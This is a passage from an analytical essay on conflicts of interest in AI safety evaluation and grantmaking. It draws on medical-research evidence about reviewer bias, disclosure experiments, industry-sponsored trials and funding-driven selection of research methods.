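Money is the easiest of the three kinds of dependence to see and refuse, but evaluators disagree about whether to refuse it. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in more established industries. Fair pay would let the field grow without relying on a few donors, who have conflicts too. Anthropic believes that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially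 or operationally. Yet Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. A pool would help most if the companies paid into it but someone else chose the evaluators. Otherwise a company could still reward a lenient evaluator by choosing it again.

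An evaluator can't do its work without access to a company's models, and charitable funding can't replace that access. Even with enough donations for ten years, METR could lose access to Anthropic's internal models in a day. It has some protection because it works with several companies and because expelling it after a critical report would look bad. A new group would have much less protection than a well-known evaluator with a public agreement. A legal right of access, like a bank supervisor's, would solve the problem more reliably than any conflict-of-interest policy.

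The prospect of a job at an AI company affects individual employees rather than the organisation, so METR's ban on company donations does not address it. Barnes has explained that METR competes directly with the AI companies for staff. A METR employee who spends months in Anthropic's offices gets to know possible future managers, who can also judge the employee's ability. If Anthropic later hires that employee, the job might come with shares worth far more than a nonprofit salary.

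Some staff also leave evaluators to start businesses that sell to the AI companies. Besiroglu and two colleagues left Epoch in 2025 to found Mechanize, a start-up that makes training environments for AI models. An AI company may also try to buy an evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of the evaluators it signed in November, for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. An offer that large could influence an evaluator far more than any fee.

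In the United States, an accounting firm generally can't audit a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for the firm within the past year. The rule restricts the firm, so employees can still change jobs. Extending it to everyone on an evaluation team would cover the moves that matter in AI, but it would also let a company get rid of METR by hiring one of its staff, and there are few other qualified evaluators.

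## Medical research: evidence on disclosure, recusal and industry money

AI safety funders and evaluators seldom publish enough for outsiders to tell whether a conflict of interest changed a decision. Medicine has had conflict-of-interest rules for much longer, and it has enough grants and clinical trials for researchers to measure some of the effects. Economists have studied grant reviewers who know an applicant's work, psychologists have tested whether disclosure protects the people who receive it, and medical researchers have compared company-funded trials with others.

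### How the NIH treats reviewers who know an applicant

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, relies on panels of working scientists to assess grant applications. The economist Danielle Li describes the procedure in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), a draft of a paper published in a journal in 2017. Up to three reviewers score each application in advance, and the panel rejects the weakest third to half without discussion. All the members discuss the rest and vote anonymously. The NIH then funds applications almost entirely in order of their average score.

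Reviewers may not discuss or vote on applications from their co-authors, advisers, former students or colleagues. The federal regulation on NIH peer review also covers close relatives, financial interests and anyone the reviewer has done research with in the past three years. The NIH director can waive the rule if there is no other practical way to get expert advice and the conflict is not serious enough to threaten the integrity of that advice. EA Funds' 2022 policy has a similar exception.

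The regulation is stricter than the Survival and Flourishing Fund about reviewers who apply for money themselves. A panel member's own application goes to a different panel, on the assumption that people who meet regularly can't be objective about one another's work. The rule also prevents two members from favouring each other's projects.

The NIH can apply such rules because it has so many reviewers. 27 UNIHTED's *The Quiet Attack On Science*, an advocacy page defending NIH peer review, reports nearly 90,000 applications a year and over 25,000 volunteer reviewers. About 30 reviewers attended the average meeting in Li's data, so a panel that loses one member still has plenty of scientists. The Long-Term Future Fund, by comparison, had five managers in 2020.

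The health department's inspector general, HHS OIG (2019), found that people nominated as NIH reviewers had typically served as temporary reviewers or received NIH grants before. AI safety funders who use their grantees as evaluators therefore follow a common practice, but they have far fewer people to choose from.

### Li's study of expertise and bias

Habryka argued against strict recusal because the manager who knew an applicant was often the only one who could judge the work. Li studied a similar trade-off in 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005 for the NIH's main type of research grant, which was worth $1.7 million on average.

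In Li's model, a panel should fund a project if its expected quality is higher than *U*, the value of the best other use of the money. A reviewer who gets a private benefit *B* from seeing related work funded will recommend such work whenever its expected quality is higher than *U* − *B*. If *U* is 60 points and *B* is 10, the reviewer will wrongly recommend related projects that score between 50 and 60. But the reviewer may also be much better than the others at telling a 50 from a 70, so the panel should still listen to an expert who is only slightly biased. If *B* is too large, the panel can't learn enough about quality from the recommendation and should ignore it.

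To measure closeness, Li checked whether a reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Scientists cite good researchers more often, so to separate closeness from quality, Li compared applicants in the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent panel members. Permanent members are similar to temporary ones as scientists but have more influence, partly because a permanent member usually writes eight to ten initial assessments and a temporary member writes one or two.

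Li also needed a measure of quality that worked for rejected applications. Applicants for these grants must show so much preliminary work that they often publish it even if the NIH turns them down. Li matched the title of each application to articles on the same topic that the applicant published within a year of the review, which was generally too soon for the grant to have paid for them. Li then measured the application's quality by how often other scientists later cited those articles.

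Bias and expertise should affect the results differently. A biased reviewer improves the chances of all close applicants, whether their work is good or bad. A better-informed reviewer improves the chances of the good ones and reduces the chances of the weak ones. Li found both patterns:

| Li's 2013 estimates | Size |
|---|---|
| Average chance of funding | 21.4% |
| Increase from one more close permanent reviewer | 0.7 percentage points |
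| Increase from bias alone | 0.5 percentage points |
| Increase per 100 later citations, without a close permanent reviewer | 0.67 percentage points |
| Increase per 100 later citations, with a close permanent reviewer | 1.09 percentage points |

The panels' bias helped applicants close to permanent members about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality would have, but the benefit of expertise was larger overall. If the panels had treated these applicants like everyone else, about 2,500 decisions would have changed, and the funded research would have produced 2 to 3 percent fewer publications and citations. The journal version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), concludes more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?*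 (2017) puts the estimated loss from excluding close reviewers at around 3 percent.

Panels also differed greatly in how well they chose applications, for reasons that had little to do with closeness. In the bottom quarter to third of panels, better applications were less likely to win funding. Li suggested that some of these panels may have had other goals, such as supporting new investigators.

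### What Li's results mean for recusal in AI safety

Li's study supports Habryka's view that removing experts has a cost, but offers little support for letting managers vote on their housemates' applications. The NIH had already excluded co-authors, advisers and colleagues, so Li measured the effect of a shared research interest among the reviewers who remained. A close friend may have a much larger *B* than a scientist who likes similar research. The friend may also know things that a citation doesn't reveal, such as whether the applicant finishes projects, but Li's data can't show whether that knowledge makes up for the bias.

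A biased NIH reviewer has to persuade a whole panel, while an AI safety grant often depends on one or two people, so the same amount of bias could change more decisions in AI safety. But if an AI safety funder recuses its only expert, the quality of its grants may fall by more than 3 percent.

Other evidence suggests that experts can be too hard on work close to their own. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned evaluators to medical research proposals and found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Experts may notice more flaws, or they may see the applicants as competitors. In a review of randomised experiments on peer review, revised in January 2026, Boudreau describes the causal evidence as still limited.

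AI safety funders could not easily repeat Li's study. With an approval rate of 21 percent, a simple comparison would need roughly 270 applicants in each group to have a good chance of detecting a ten-point advantage for applicants the reviewers know. Detecting a half-point advantage would take over 100,000 in each group. A fund with a few thousand applications could detect serious favouritism, but not a bias as small as the one Li found.

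It would also need a measure of success. Li acknowledged that citations are an imperfect measure even in medicine, because scientists may cite colleagues just for being famous. In AI safety, the people who cite a paper may be friends of its author and of the grantmaker who paid for it, so citation counts could reflect the same bias they are meant to detect. Many grants also pay for policy work, training or a career change, which may never produce a paper.

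Li was also concerned about people who never apply. A student from a minority group or a rural institution might see a field full of insiders and choose another career. Comparing applications would miss this loss, which could be considerable in AI safety, where EA Funds recruited its managers privately.

### Advisers who disclosed a conflict exaggerated more

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observed in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every conflict-of-interest policy relies on disclosure. The best-known evidence against disclosure comes from experiments by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, which Cain describes in the dissertation *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

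In the first experiment, 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. The estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars after seeing each jar from a distance for about ten seconds. They earned more for accurate guesses. The advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, while the others had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one of the two conflicted groups, a note in large type under the advice told the estimator how the adviser was paid.

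The jars held $18.16 on average:

| Average per jar | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's error, in either direction | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

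Disclosure led advisers to raise their advice by another $4. Estimators trusted the advice less, but the gap between it and their guesses grew by less than $2.50. They made larger errors and earned less, although the fall in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

After disclosure, guesses that were far too high and far too low averaged out to almost exactly the right answer, so the accurate average doesn't show that disclosure helped. Nearly everyone also tended to underestimate the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought an estimator closer to the truth by accident.

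Cain and colleagues addressed this problem in a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout and received detailed information about each house. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000 whether or not they disclosed how they were paid. Advisers with a conflict suggested $236,137 when they did not disclose it and $255,394 when they had to write out a disclosure by hand.

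Cain gives two reasons why disclosure might make advice worse. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing. Listeners find it hard to ignore a number after hearing it. In another of Cain's experiments, 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted their answers to be too high or too low. These warnings had no significant effect, and the students' answers still followed the suggestions.

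### When disclosure works better

*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews several later experiments with more encouraging results. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners learned how good the advice had been and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found the same when listeners could punish bad advice. In Sah's experiments, disclosure helped when it reminded advisers of a professional duty to put patients first.

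Cain and Banker doubt that these results apply to ordinary medical practice. In Koch and Schmidt's experiment, advisers knew the true value within a narrow range, so listeners could often tell afterwards that an adviser had lied. Church and Kuang's system automatically punished a bad adviser once the listener chose to impose penalties. Real doctors can usually believe, or at least plausibly claim, that a biased recommendation was right for the patient. Cain was defending his own earlier work, but the objection is reasonable. It applies even more strongly to AI safety, where a grantmaker who recommends a friend's speculative project can nearly always give an honest argument for it.

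Disclosure may also prevent some conflicts. In experiments where advisers could turn down a payment that created a conflict, having to disclose the payment made them more likely to refuse it. A disclosure requirement would therefore help with gifts, consulting fees and new board seats, which a grantmaker can refuse, but not much with an existing marriage or friendship.

Laws that make drug companies publish their payments to doctors have had mixed results. According to *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several types of branded and generic drugs. The federal law had little effect on average payments, but companies paid more money to fewer doctors. In states that required public disclosure, payments fell for doctors who accepted less than $100 and rose for those who accepted more. If grantmakers respond similarly, publication might discourage small favours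 while leaving the most serious ties in place.

These experiments are more relevant to internal disclosure than to public disclosure, which Open Philanthropy gave up in 2017. An investigator who tells a manager about a friendship and then recommends the friend's project is in much the same position as Cain's advisers. The manager will probably discount the recommendation too little, and the investigator may argue harder for the project because they have disclosed the friendship. Public disclosure has the same weakness for donors who rely on the recommendation, but it also lets people with no part in the decision examine the grant and complain.

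Sah, Loewenstein and Cain also found that after a disclosure, people trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation of dishonesty. The pressure fell when they could refuse privately. A manager who turns down a colleague's friend may feel the same discomfort. This supports two ideas from the Long-Term Future Fund debate, that colleagues should vote anonymously and that the conflicted manager should not see the colleagues' written evaluation. Coefficient could similarly let an approver request an independent review without revealing to the investigator who requested it.

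The comparison is limited because Cain's advisers were students in a game with coin jars, who didn't know the people they advised and could earn money by misleading them. Grantmakers work with the same colleagues for years, usually share their goals and have a reputation to protect. They may therefore exaggerate less, but they may also trust one another more, which can let an unintentional bias go unnoticed for longer.

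### Company-funded trials

Drug and device companies pay for many of the studies that doctors use to judge their products. In 2017 Cochrane, an organisation that combines evidence from medical studies, published an updated review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. It included 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies with others.

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that a product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The evidence on harmful side effects was too uncertain to show a difference.

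Sponsored studies scored no worse on most standard measures of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and were more often well blinded, meaning that patients or researchers didn't know who got which treatment. A company can still influence a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a weak alternative, choosing a convenient outcome or leaving disappointing results unpublished. Part of the difference in results may not come from bias, since companies have good reason to pay for large trials of drugs they expect to work.

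In sponsored studies, the conclusions also matched the results less often. A careful reader can notice a mismatch if the results are public. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's October 2026 assessment, so readers couldn't check for one. But METR wrote its own conclusions and took no money from Anthropic, which puts it in a better position than many researchers who write up sponsored trials.

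The risk ratios don't estimate bias in AI safety research. Lundh and colleagues could compare many studies that tested whether a product worked. AI evaluators often examine different models with different methods and levels of access, and there are too few evaluators to compare a large sponsored group with a large independent one. Their findings can also be hard to classify as good or bad for the company, as METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup was.

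### How funding can shift results without dishonesty

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, a 2017 paper by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, describes how companies can influence science without changing any researcher's work. Researchers honestly disagree about methods, and some methods happen to give results that suit a company. The company funds researchers who already use those methods, which lets them run more studies, train more students and publish more papers, so their approach becomes more common.

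Suppose 100 researchers each run one study of a drug. Half use a method that favours the drug 80 percent of the time and half use one that favours it 40 percent of the time, so 60 of the 100 results are favourable. The drug's manufacturer then pays everyone in the first group to run two more studies. That group now has 120 favourable results out of 150, and the other group still has 20 out of 50. The overall favourable share has risen from 60 percent to 70 percent (140 out of 200), though nobody has changed their method or misreported a result.

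Holman and Bruner's main example is a group of drugs for irregular heartbeats. After a heart attack, patients with many extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so some researchers judged the drugs by whether they suppressed those beats. Others wanted evidence that patients lived longer. Drug companies supported the researchers who looked at suppression, and doctors prescribed the drugs widely. In a trial sponsored by the US government and reported in 1989, 7.7 percent of patients taking either of two such drugs had died, compared with 3.0 percent on a placebo.

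Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher of science, discussed the dangers of AI funding in a September 2026 essay, *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money*. Selection of this kind is easy to imagine in AI safety. A company that intends to keep building more powerful models can use research on controlling them, such as Redwood's, but has much less use for MIRI's argument that companies should stop. If AI companies and their shareholders fund control research more than work like MIRI's, it will produce more papers, jobs and experienced researchers, and newcomers may take its greater size as a sign that experts consider it more promising. Control research may deserve the money on its merits, but the amount of funding isn't good evidence that it does.

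Elmore's accusation that Coefficient Giving serves Anthropic's interests could be true even if Coefficient's staff sincerely prefer researchers who think AI companies can develop the technology safely, and no one is trying to protect Moskovitz's investment. In that case, an audit of individual grants for friendships or shareholdings would find nothing wrong. Disclosure and recusal wouldn't help either, because the influence would come from which kinds of work receive money over many years.

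In medicine, large public funders such as the NIH can pay for research that companies would rather avoid. AI safety also gets some government money but depends far more on Coefficient. One funder's honest preferences can therefore strongly influence which methods survive. A new funder would reduce that influence only if it supported different approaches.

Counting deaths also gave researchers a clear test of the heart drugs. AI safety researchers can test their methods on smaller failures, such as a model that deceives its users in an experiment, but they can't run a trial on the catastrophe that many of these methods are supposed to prevent. A mistaken approach could therefore keep attracting money for much longer than the heart drugs did.
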